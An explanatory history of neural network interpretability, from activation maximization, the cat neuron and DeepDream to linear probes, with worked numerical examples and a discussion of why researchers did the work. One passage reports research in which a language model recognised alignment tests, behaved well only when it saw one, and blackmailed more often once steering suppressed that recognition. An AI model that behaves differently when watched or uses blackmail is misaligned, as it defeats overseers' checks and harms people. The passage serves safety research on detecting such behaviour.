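# How neural network interpretability began in curiosity and became an AI safety agenda

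## What it means to look inside a neural network, and what counts as a reason to do so

Neural network interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Interpretability researchers look for inputs that strongly activate one part of a trained network, test what information its inner layers carry, or try to trace a computation from input to output. In the early 2010s they mostly presented this work as science or engineering. From about 2019, a growing number of them argued for it as a way to make advanced AI safe. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the part of the field that tries to reverse engineer networks, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write that two things set this part apart, its ambition to explain the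 whole computation and its strong motivation towards AI safety.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers called a vector, which can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron.

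A simple network can measure how much two pixels, left and right, differ in brightness, with each brightness between 0 and 1. It has two neurons in the middle. Neuron A has weight +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right, and neuron B has the opposite weights. The output neuron adds A and B, with a weight of 1 for each. If the left pixel is at 0.9 and the right at 0.2, A comes to 0.7 and B to −0.7, which becomes 0 because it is negative. The activation vector is (0.7, 0) and the output is 0.7. Swapping the pixels changes the vector to (0, 0.7) but not the output. This network is easy to understand because A detects a picture that is brighter on the left, B detects one that is brighter on the right, and the output neuron combines them to detect an edge in either direction.

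Engineers almost never choose the weights of a real network by hand. They start with random weights and adjust them with a procedure called gradient descent. Suppose the weight from A to the output starts at 0.5. For the first picture, the output is then 0.35 when it should be 0.7, so the squared error is 0.1225. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.35 − 0.7) × 0.7, or −0.49. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.049 to 0.549, and that change alone brings the output to 0.384 and the squared error to about 0.100. The weight from B doesn't change, because B's activation was zero and its weight had no effect on the output. Training repeats this process for all the weights at once, over many examples.

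An image classifier is a larger version of the same thing. It takes in thousands of pixel values and outputs one score for each category, such as "beagle" or "teapot". A language model takes in text that has been split into words and word fragments and converted to numbers, and it outputs a probability for every word or fragment that might come next. Repeatedly picking one, adding it to the text and running the model again produces sentences.

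### Why visible weights explain so little

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can look up every weight in it, but the weights are hard to interpret because no one wrote them to mean anything. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that in an ordinary program, such as a delivery app, a customer can tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. People looking into a large model, he says, see "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow carry out the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that engineers design the rules of training, but not the particular behaviour that results.

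The tiny network was readable because its inputs were pixels, whose meaning was already known. Deeper in a large network, a weight of 0.3 might connect neuron 212 of one layer to neuron 447 of the next, and that number can't be interpreted until someone finds out what the two neurons respond to. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. Nobody can follow the code without knowing what the variables store. He adds that papers often show the weights of the first layer, which connect to the red, green and blue of the image, but almost never those of any other layer. Much of the field's technique is meant to find out what the variables store. Feature visualization constructs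 an image that a neuron responds to strongly, and probes test whether a layer's activations contain a given piece of information.

A neuron may also respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying the activations by the matching numbers in a feature's direction and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. The first feature reads as 1 and each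 of the others as −0.5, which the usual rule of setting negative values to zero removes, so the reading is exact. If the first two features occur together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Packing three features into two neurons therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, but someone who studies only the first neuron will see it react to all three. The room for features grows quickly as neurons are added, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of neurons.

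Neural networks are also hard to understand because they are so large. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them. Olah said in 2021 that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Two reasons for one experiment

One possible reason to look inside a neural network is curiosity. In curiosity-driven research, the researcher chooses a question because they want to know the answer, not because they expect it to be useful. The term overlaps with "basic research", whose definitions vary. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Basic vs. Applied Research* defines basic research by motive, the scientist's curiosity or interest in a question. Eurostat's *Basic research* (2021) defines it by purpose, as work that aims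 at new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view", a phrase also used in the *Frascati Manual* (2015), the guide that statisticians use to classify research. These criteria can classify the same work differently, since a curious researcher may have an application in mind, and a researcher with none in mind may be doing the work only because the job requires it. Official statistics also have a category called oriented basic research, for fundamental work that is expected to help solve problems later. When Calvert (2004) interviewed British and American scientists and policy-makers for *The Idea of ‘Basic Research’ in Language and Practice*, she found six definitions in use.

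A different kind of answer is a theory of change, a term from the evaluation of social programmes. AIFS's *What is theory of change?*, citing the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, describes it as an explicit account of how and why a programme should work, for whom and under what conditions. TASO, a British evaluation centre, quotes an older formulation, "a chain of causal assumptions" that connects resources and activities to outcomes. Writing the chain down lets people test its links. AI safety researchers have adopted the phrase, sometimes as "theory of impact". The catalogue *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has a "Theory of Change" entry for interpretability work on concrete safety problems: researchers apply their skills to such problems, this produces tools for monitoring and control, and the tools help detect things like hidden goals in a model.

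Both answers can fit the same piece of work. In 2025 Anthropic ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When the team subtracted that direction from the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering, misbehaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%.

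Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 position paper from the company's interpretability team, describes this research problem in two ways. The first starts from a theory of change. People need to be able to check whether future models are aligned, and a model that acts differently under test defeats the check. Researchers therefore take a current model that does this and see whether steering can stop it. In the second, which follows Lindsey's description of how his team works, the team simply wondered how the model would behave if steering led it to take a test for real use, and found that it blackmailed more often in the test scenarios. The vector and the 8% are the same in both versions, so a reader who had only the result would need other evidence to tell which reason started the work.

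### Motive, stated purpose, funding and use

In a talk to interpretability researchers, *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025) used the example of Galileo's telescope to argue for following one's curiosity. In 1609 Galileo took his telescope up the bell tower in Venice and showed the Senate ships fifty miles out, hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no military purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter.

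The story is useful here because it distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Galileo's private motive was curiosity about the heavens, but the purpose he gave the Senate was sighting ships. The Senate's reason to pay was naval advantage, and the telescope became famous for a fourth reason, as evidence that the Earth is one planet among others. Nobody could have worked out the other three from any one of these. Even the motive is open to argument. A reader objected that Bau had made it look like idle curiosity when Galileo had long wrestled with the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph.

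Private motive is the hardest of the four to establish. The best evidence is something the researcher wrote at the time with no audience to win over, such as a letter or a notebook, though people flatter themselves even there. More often there is only recollection, and people tend to remember their motives in a way that fits their present circumstances. Olah's 2021 interview is an example. One reason he gives is pure curiosity. If an alien organism landed that could do what neural networks do, he says, biologists would fight for the right to study it. He also gives a safety reason, that testing finds only the faults somebody thought to test for. But he was speaking about seven years after he took up the subject, as a founder of a company devoted to AI safety, to an interviewer who opened by describing his previous eight years as a contribution to the alignment problem. He may well have had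 both reasons in 2014, but the interview, though good evidence of his motives in 2021, is weaker evidence of his earlier ones. Amodei's short history of the field has the same weakness, and he admits that his own experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences it. It also comes straight after his list of the dangers of opaque AI, which makes the early work on images look like the first stage of a safety programme.

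Outsiders' guesses are worse evidence of researchers' motives. In a forum thread, *From a recent interview between Bill Gates & Sam Altman*, one commenter suspects that many interpretability researchers are really moved by curiosity about making AI more capable and "don't want to admit it", perhaps even to themselves. Researchers couldn't refute this by denying it, because the commenter already expects them to.

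The purpose stated in a paper is much easier to find. The text has a date, and its authors cannot revise it later to suit events, but they wrote it for reviewers, employers and readers. Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, an article on Calvert's work, reports her finding that scientists can tailor their work to look more applied, and can also use the label "basic research" to shield it from demands for usefulness. So researchers may have had safety in mind without mentioning it, or may have discussed it in an introduction even though it did not decide what they studied. They may also have had more than one purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a forum post on OpenAI's attempt to train models that are easier to read, gives its main theory of impact as training a fully interpretable model of moderate size, and in the next sentence expresses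 the hope that such a model would help towards a theory of cognition in general.

Grant announcements, calls for proposals and statements of company strategy are good evidence of why a funder supported research, but poor evidence of why the researcher did it. The British state sent out HMS *Beagle* to survey and chart coastlines, as The Oxford Scientist's *Science for science's sake* recalls, while Darwin followed his own questions on board. A funder can also value curiosity for its economic benefits. Laura Bernardi, speaking for the Swiss National Science Foundation in *Basic research is a public good*, defends curiosity-driven science partly as a source of growth for private firms. Companies can have several reasons and stress one of them. The essay *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests that AI companies stand to gain from interpretability because it shows them where their models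 are inefficient, but this is a conjecture about their interests and doesn't document a decision. Amodei's essay is firmer evidence, because he argues at length for interpretability on safety grounds and also says that Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

Later use leaves the most public evidence, in citations, products and published safety tests, but it is also the most prone to distortion by hindsight. A citation may be a courtesy, and a company's account of how it used a method is not independent. People also remember successes more than failures. The Morgridge Institute's *Curiosity-driven research explained* credits such research with nine in ten of the remedies in a medicine cabinet, but acknowledges that "failures" often outnumber successes along the way. Tracing research back from those remedies would miss most of the failures.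 One should also check which research led to the use. The team that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a direction from a single pair of prompts, although, as Google DeepMind notes, the field had by then put enormous effort into a far more elaborate method, the sparse autoencoder.

Evidence can bear on the history of interpretability if we distinguish between motive, stated purpose, funding and use. Did the people who first looked inside neural networks do it out of curiosity, or did some of them have safety, better models or a puzzle about language in mind from the start? Did the work become part of an AI safety agenda because the researchers changed their reasons, because new people and funders brought their own, or because the same work was described differently? And what follows for anyone choosing a research question now? In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Richard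 Ngo argues that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that for the greatest breakthroughs a theory of change would have been almost impossible to state in advance. He reads the history of AI in that light, but admits that it is easy to "retrodict" support for such a view.

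## The first pictures of what neurons respond to, 2009 to 2015

By 2009 researchers routinely displayed the first-layer weights of an image network as small pictures, which usually showed an edge or a pen stroke. For higher layers, some researchers added these pictures together in proportion to the connecting weights, but this left out the nonlinear function each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), a technical report from the University of Montreal, proposed a more general method called activation maximization. Most of the pictures in this period were made with some version of it.

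### Activation maximization

An easy way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this leaves a lot of guesswork. Somebody has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and only a small part of each image may matter. They treated every pixel as a number they could adjust, so the search wasn't limited to existing images.

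The method is gradient descent turned around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes, in whatever direction raises the activation of one chosen neuron. As a formula, the aim is to find

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, θ stands for the trained weights, and h_ij(θ, x) is the activation of neuron i in layer j. "Arg max" means the x that gives the largest activation. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the norm of the image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without such a limit, the search could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

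Erhan and colleagues started with an image whose pixels were random values between 0 and 1. They calculated the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and moved the image a step in the direction of the gradient. Then they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset and repeated the process until the activation hardly rose any more.

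We can do this by hand for the two-pixel edge detector from the previous section. Its output is the absolute difference in brightness between the left and right pixels. Suppose the norm must be 1 and the random start is (0.8, 0.6), which gives an output of 0.2. Brightening the left pixel raises the output and brightening the right pixel lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, −1). With a step size of 0.5, the image becomes (1.3, 0.1), which rescales to about (1.00, 0.08) and gives an output of 0.92. The gradient is still (1, −1), so the next step leads to (1.50, −0.42), which rescales to (0.96, −0.27) and gives an output of 1.23. Further steps approach (0.71, −0.71), where the output has its maximum of 1.41. The negative value means that the pixel is darker than black on the original scale. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values because keeping the pixels of their digit images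 between 0 and 1 made the results worse.

If the search starts from (0.6, 0.8) instead, it ends at (−0.71, 0.71), the opposite edge. The neuron responds to both edges, but each run finds only one. Erhan and colleagues expected this problem in real networks and tried nine random starts for each neuron. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture, even in the third layer. They also fed each finished picture back into the network and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was made for and not the others. The pictures for some third-layer neurons showed digit-like shapes in networks trained on handwriting and corners in networks trained on photographs.

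These images were very small, though, with digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 by 12. When the team tried patches of 20 by 20, different starting points no longer gave matching results. They suspected that the method had worked only because the images were so simple, and hoped that convolutional networks, which were then becoming popular, would make it work on larger ones.

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and their co-authors with introducing the problem of calculating a neuron's best stimulus. But the idea is slightly older, and later users of the method also cited a 2005 article by Berkes and Wiskott in the *Journal of Vision*.

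### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues applied the method to a much larger network. They took one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from its internal description of them. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

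The team then checked whether any single neuron could tell faces from other things. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds, counted every image above the threshold as a face, and kept the best score. The best neuron was right on 81.7% of 37,000 test images, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Choosing the best of many neurons raises the score, but the team gave a simpler method the same advantage. They compared the test images with each of 100,000 patches cut from the training images, and the best patch scored 74%. When they removed the training frames with detectable faces and retrained the network, its best neuron scored 72.5%. This is good evidence that the original neuron's accuracy came from training on faces in the videos.

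The cat neuron that made the network famous was weaker. It separated cat faces from other images with an accuracy of about 75%, when always answering "no cat" would again have scored about 65%. To see what the two neurons responded to, Le and colleagues collected the test images that activated them most. They also ran activation maximization, which produced a human face for one neuron and a cat's face for the other. The cat neuron tended to respond more to cats than to other things, but it was wrong about one image in four, so it was a less reliable cat detector than its picture suggests.

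### From a neuron back to the pixels

In 2012 a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 16.4% of the images, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Many such networks contain max-pooling layers, which divide these responses into small regions and pass on only the largest response in each region.

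In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which part of a real image had caused a given activation. They ran the image through the network, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining one backwards. Pooling makes this difficult because it discards information. If a region holds the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, only the 0.9 goes on to the next layer. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the position of the largest value. On the way back, they put the signal in that position and zeros in the other three. They then set negative values to zero, applied the layer's filters in flipped form, and repeated these steps for each layer until they reached the pixels. They called this backward network a deconvolutional network. The resulting image resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which only the relevant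 structure remains.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2013) displayed the nine image patches that activated each filter most strongly, alongside reconstructions of the patterns in them that the filter responded to. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The photographs for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

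A picture like this could still be misleading, so Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over the photographs and watched the activations. When the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction, the filter's activity dropped sharply. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball changed the network's label to "tennis ball".

They also used the pictures to improve the network. AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and its second layer contained false patterns, which they blamed on the first layer's filters being applied at positions too far apart. They reduced these filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. On ImageNet's validation images, the top-five error fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. The improvement may not be entirely due to the pictures,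 because the new network also had more connections in its middle layers, and halving the step meant applying each first-layer filter at about four times as many positions. But one training run took around twelve days, so it was useful to have a good hint about what to change.

A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, returned to Erhan's approach and generated a picture for a whole category, such as a breed of dog. They looked for the image I that maximizes

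S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the network's score for category c. The second term penalizes large pixel values, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and does the work of Erhan's fixed norm. They began with a blank image instead of noise. They also chose the raw score and not the probability that the network derives from it. Suppose there are only two categories, with scores of 2 and 1. The first then has a probability of 73%. Lowering the other score to −1 raises this to 95%, although the image has become no more typical of the first category. When the team tried maximizing the probability, the pictures came out less distinct.

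The same paper introduced saliency maps, which use the gradient without changing the image. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and these often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan's team had trained their network only on category labels, not object positions. They also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution is almost the same calculation as the gradient, differing only in how it treats the rule that sets negative values to zero.

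Unlike Erhan's method, deconvolution depends on a record of which value was largest in each pooling region. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network without max-pooling and reports that deconvolution failed to give sharp, recognizable pictures for that network's higher layers. Zeiler and Fergus had objected that Erhan's method needs a carefully chosen starting point and doesn't show the variety of things a neuron responds to. The second objection describes the problem with the edge detector above.

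### Are single neurons special?

All of this work assumed that a single neuron is a sensible thing to study. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption. Dumitru Erhan, who had moved to Google, was a co-author.

Szegedy and colleagues went back to searching existing images. A single neuron is only one axis of a layer's activation space, and one can score an image along any other direction in the same way, as with the overlapping features in the previous section. For both handwritten digits and AlexNet, they searched images the network had not seen in training for those that scored highest on single neurons and on random directions. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. One random direction, for instance, brought together digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded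 that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

The evidence consists of rows of images that the team judged by eye. It shows that a neuron isn't necessarily special just because the images that activate it most are similar. It is weaker evidence that neurons are not special at all, because the top images in almost any direction will resemble each other if the network gives similar images similar activation vectors. Szegedy and colleagues also wrote that earlier work inspecting single units had had "relatively little utility beyond confirming certain intuitions" about how complex the learned representations were.

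Their other finding also came from optimizing the input. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network misclassify it, and found changes too slight to see. AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Networks trained separately on different data also misclassified many of the altered images.

### DeepDream

By 2015 it was clear that activation maximization on large photographs needed regularization, an extra condition that favours images with some of the properties of photographs, such as neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Without it, the search tends to find fine noise that activates the neuron strongly but has no recognizable content. Yosinski and colleagues introduced several new conditions of this kind in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) and released two free tools. One generated pictures for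 the features at each layer. The other showed every activation live while the user moved in front of a webcam, which the team had found a good way to build intuitions.

The same month, on 18 June, Google published *Inceptionism*, a blog post by two of its engineers and an intern (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). It began with pictures of categories, including bananas, made from noise. The most instructive pictures showed dumbbells, every one with a muscular arm attached. The writers suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. A test on ordinary photographs might never have revealed this, since a network that relies on the arm will still get most gym pictures right.

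They then started from a photograph instead of noise, and amplified whatever a whole layer had already detected instead of targeting a single neuron or category. A simple version of this goal is to maximize the sum of the layer's squared activations. If a cloud activates a bird feature at 0.7 and a tower feature at 0.1, the slope of the sum is 1.4 for the bird and 0.2 for the tower, so the next step favours the bird seven to one. The cloud then looks a little more like a bird, which activates the bird feature more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers produced strokes and ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. They could produce new scenes indefinitely by zooming in slightly after each round and feeding the result back in.

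The pictures spread before anyone had explained them. A MetaFilter thread, *teaching the machine to hallucinate* (2015), from the evening before the date on the *Inceptionism* post, already refers to "that image of melting squirrels that's been going around lately". A user called neurologic (2015) linked to the post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it received 797 points and 156 comments. In July Google released the code, under the name DeepDream, and artists began to use it. The page *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) shows one artist switching between layers to find rarer shapes among the "puppy slugs" that everyone else was getting. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall that the code grew into "a small art movement" while they and their colleagues continued the research behind it.

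### Olah's dead ends

The intern was Chris Olah, who had made several less successful attempts to understand the inside of neural networks before DeepDream. He later described roughly his first three years of this work as full of false starts, such as visualizing very small networks and concentrating on dimensionality reduction.

His essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* is about small networks. If a layer has only two or three neurons, one can draw its whole activation space and watch each layer stretch and bend the data until a straight line separates the categories. Topology, the mathematics of shapes that bend without tearing, then gives strict results about what a network can do. Suppose one category is a disc and the other a ring around it. If every layer has only two neurons and never sends two different points to the same place, the ring will always surround the disc, and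 no straight line can separate them. With a third neuron, the network can lift the disc out of the plane and separate it from the ring. The argument is complete, but it depends on seeing the entire space, which is impossible for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

Researchers tried to get round that limit with dimensionality reduction. It replaces each long activation vector with two or three numbers, chosen so that similar vectors stay close together, which can then be plotted as a map. In *Visualizing Representations* Olah wrote that the technique, "thoughtfully applied, can give us a lot of traction on understanding neural networks". The map shows which inputs produce similar activations in a layer. But it has to distort the distances (four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, but not on a flat page), and it doesn't show what any neuron does with the information.

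He helped make DeepDream, the best-known result of the period, and it excited him. But he wrote that it took him "another two or so years" to digest what it meant and how to use it as a scientific tool. He and his colleagues published much improved pictures of single neurons in 2017, which fits his account.

### The reasons they gave

The clearest statement of curiosity comes from the cat-neuron project. Le and colleagues gave a practical reason for the work, which was to get useful features without paying people to label images. "Perhaps more importantly", they wrote, it would answer an intriguing question about the brain. Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one category or even one person, and the team wanted to know whether such a cell could arise from unlabelled experience alone. If it could, a baby might learn to group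 faces together just by seeing a lot of them. The team used a thousand computers to study a question that no product depended on, but the same network also had a practical benefit, raising accuracy on a 22,000-category version of ImageNet from 9.3% to 15.8%.

Szegedy and colleagues also presented their results mainly as surprises worth explaining, as their title suggests. But they did try training on the altered images, and found signs that this reduced errors.

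Zeiler and Fergus wanted both to understand convolutional networks and to improve them. They found it "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint that nobody knew how the networks worked so well, and said that without this knowledge, developing better models came down to trial and error. Theirs is also the only paper here in which looking inside a network led directly to a better one. Erhan and colleagues hoped to learn how and why deep networks work, and planned to use the pictures to explain why some networks made fewer errors than others. They also wanted to compare artificial neurons with those of the visual cortex. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to understand what a network had learned about how objects look, and then used their method to locate objects.

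So much of this work was explicitly aimed at better models, and curiosity was seldom the only motive. The papers probably overstate the practical side a little, since an improvement on ImageNet was easy for reviewers to appreciate. Casual remarks put less emphasis on practical aims. Vincent Vanhoucke, commenting on the DeepDream post, called it "the most fun we've had in the office in a while" and said he and his colleagues had turned some of the images into giant posters. He also found the research deeply interesting, but not because neural networks were unusually opaque, since he thought any model complex enough for a real task was just as hard to inspect.

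The funding was ordinary for computer science. Zeiler and Fergus thanked the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation's fellowship programme, and Simonyan and colleagues had a grant from the European Research Council and a graphics card from NVIDIA. Neither these researchers nor Erhan, Le and their colleagues argued that the work would help to control dangerous AI. Mordvintsev and colleagues came closest when they discussed the dumbbells and asked how anyone could check that a network had learned the right features. But they were thinking of training mishaps in an image classifier, and they listed this kind of checking alongside better architectures and a new tool for artists.

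## Probing hidden layers for information, 2015 to 2019

Activation maximization is much harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers who studied language networks mostly ran existing sentences through them and examined the activations, at first often by eye. From 2016, many trained a small classifier, called a probe, to analyze them.

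### Cells that remember an open quotation mark

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied networks that read text one character at a time and predict the next character. A recurrent network of this kind carries a vector of activations along from each character to the next. The type they concentrated on, the LSTM (long short-term memory), also has memory cells. At each step the new value of a cell is

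c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × g

Here c_(t−1) is the old value and g is a candidate new value between −1 and 1. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current character and its earlier activations. f controls how much of the old value to keep, and i controls how much of the new one to add. A cell could track a quotation by switching to 1 at the opening mark (f = 0, i = 1, g = 1), staying at 1 during the quotation (f = 1, i = 0) and returning to 0 at the closing mark (f = 0, i = 0). Karpathy and colleagues called writing weights by hand to do this a simple exercise, but as far as they knew, nobody had shown that training on real text produces such weights.

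In 2015, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, then coloured each character of the text according to the value of one cell in the network. One cell started high on each line and declined with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotations, comments or the brackets after an "if". The quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100.

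Hand-picked cells don't show how much of a network one can read this way. But the team also compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. On the Linux code, the LSTM had its largest advantage on characters such as brackets, and its lead on closing braces was greatest when the opening brace was up to about 60 characters back. So the network was storing information across long stretches of text, whether or not the coloured cells held all of it.

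Karpathy and colleagues wrote the paper mostly for engineering reasons. They complained that better networks were hard to design because existing ones were poorly understood, and they sorted the LSTM's mistakes by cause. A network with 26 times as many parameters made about 44,000 fewer errors, but about 36,000 of those were errors that a model looking at nine characters or fewer could have avoided. They concluded that the field might need new designs, not just larger networks.

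### How a linear probe works

A person looking at one cell at a time will miss information that is spread over many cells. A probe can combine them. To build one, a researcher freezes the network so that its weights no longer change, runs labelled examples through it, and records the activation vector of one layer for each example. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from these vectors alone, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. For a linear probe, the classifier is

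p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W has one row of weights for each possible label, and b adds a constant to each label's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

We can probe the middle layer of the two-pixel edge detector from the first section for information about which side of a picture is brighter. The layer's activations were (0.7, 0) for a picture that was brighter on the left and (0, 0.7) for its mirror image. With all the probe's weights at zero, both labels have a probability of 50%. One step of gradient descent on the two pictures, with a step size of 1, gives the "left" row the weights (0.35, −0.35) and the "right" row the opposite. The scores for the first picture are then 0.245 and −0.245, and the probability of "left" rises to 62%. A new picture with activations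 (0, 0.2) gets a probability of 53% for "right", which is correct. The probe will also classify every other picture correctly, as long as the two sides differ. A probe on the output neuron can't do better than guessing, because the output is 0.7 for both of the original pictures.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing it to a thermometer that one can place at many points in a network without disturbing it. They started from information theory. Each layer calculates its activations from those of the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about an image's category than the raw pixels do. Alain and Bengio argued that the later layers make this information easier to use. For example, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as computer code may contain the same information,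 but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

To measure this, they placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, with one tiny rise in between. This steady improvement surprised them because the network was trained only on its final answer. They suggested that explaining it might lead to new basic concepts.

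Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a problem that a network's final accuracy alone would not have shown. They built a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

Two of Alain and Bengio's observations became important later. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network had been trained, so a good score doesn't prove that a network has learned something. And some layers of another image classifier had so many activations that a probe would have needed several gigabytes of weights. A probe that large can fit even random labels, which would make the measurement meaningless, so they used only 1,000 randomly chosen activations from each layer.

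### What a sentence vector contains

Alain and Bengio used the network's own categories as labels, but pointed out that one could use a probe to look for anything. Linguists had many properties to look for, such as tense and parts of speech. In 2016 Xing Shi and two colleagues at the University of Southern California studied networks that translated English into French or German. Such a network first turns the English sentence into a vector, then produces the translation from that vector. The networks were trained without explicit information about grammar, but a probe could usually tell from the vector whether the English sentence was active or passive. Vectors from a network that only reproduced its English input were of little use for this. This suggested that learning to translate had required the network to pick up some syntax.

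Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, asked even simpler questions. At the time, people compared methods for making sentence vectors by how well the vectors worked in some application, which gave little idea of what the vectors contained. Adi and colleagues took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained probes to predict from a sentence's vector how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two given words came first. Their probes were small networks with one hidden layer rather than linear classifiers.

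"Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks" compared vectors from an LSTM that had learned to reproduce sentences with simple averages of each sentence's word vectors. In one test, a probe had to predict which of eight ranges a sentence's length fell into. Always choosing the most common range would be right 20.1% of the time. The probe was right 82% to 87% of the time with the LSTM vectors and 45% to 65% with the averages, although an average does not obviously record how many words went into it. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel out, so the average vector gets shorter as the sentence gets longer, and the probe could use this difference. If the word vectors were random and had length 1, the average of 5 would have a length of about 0.45 and the average of 20 about 0.22.

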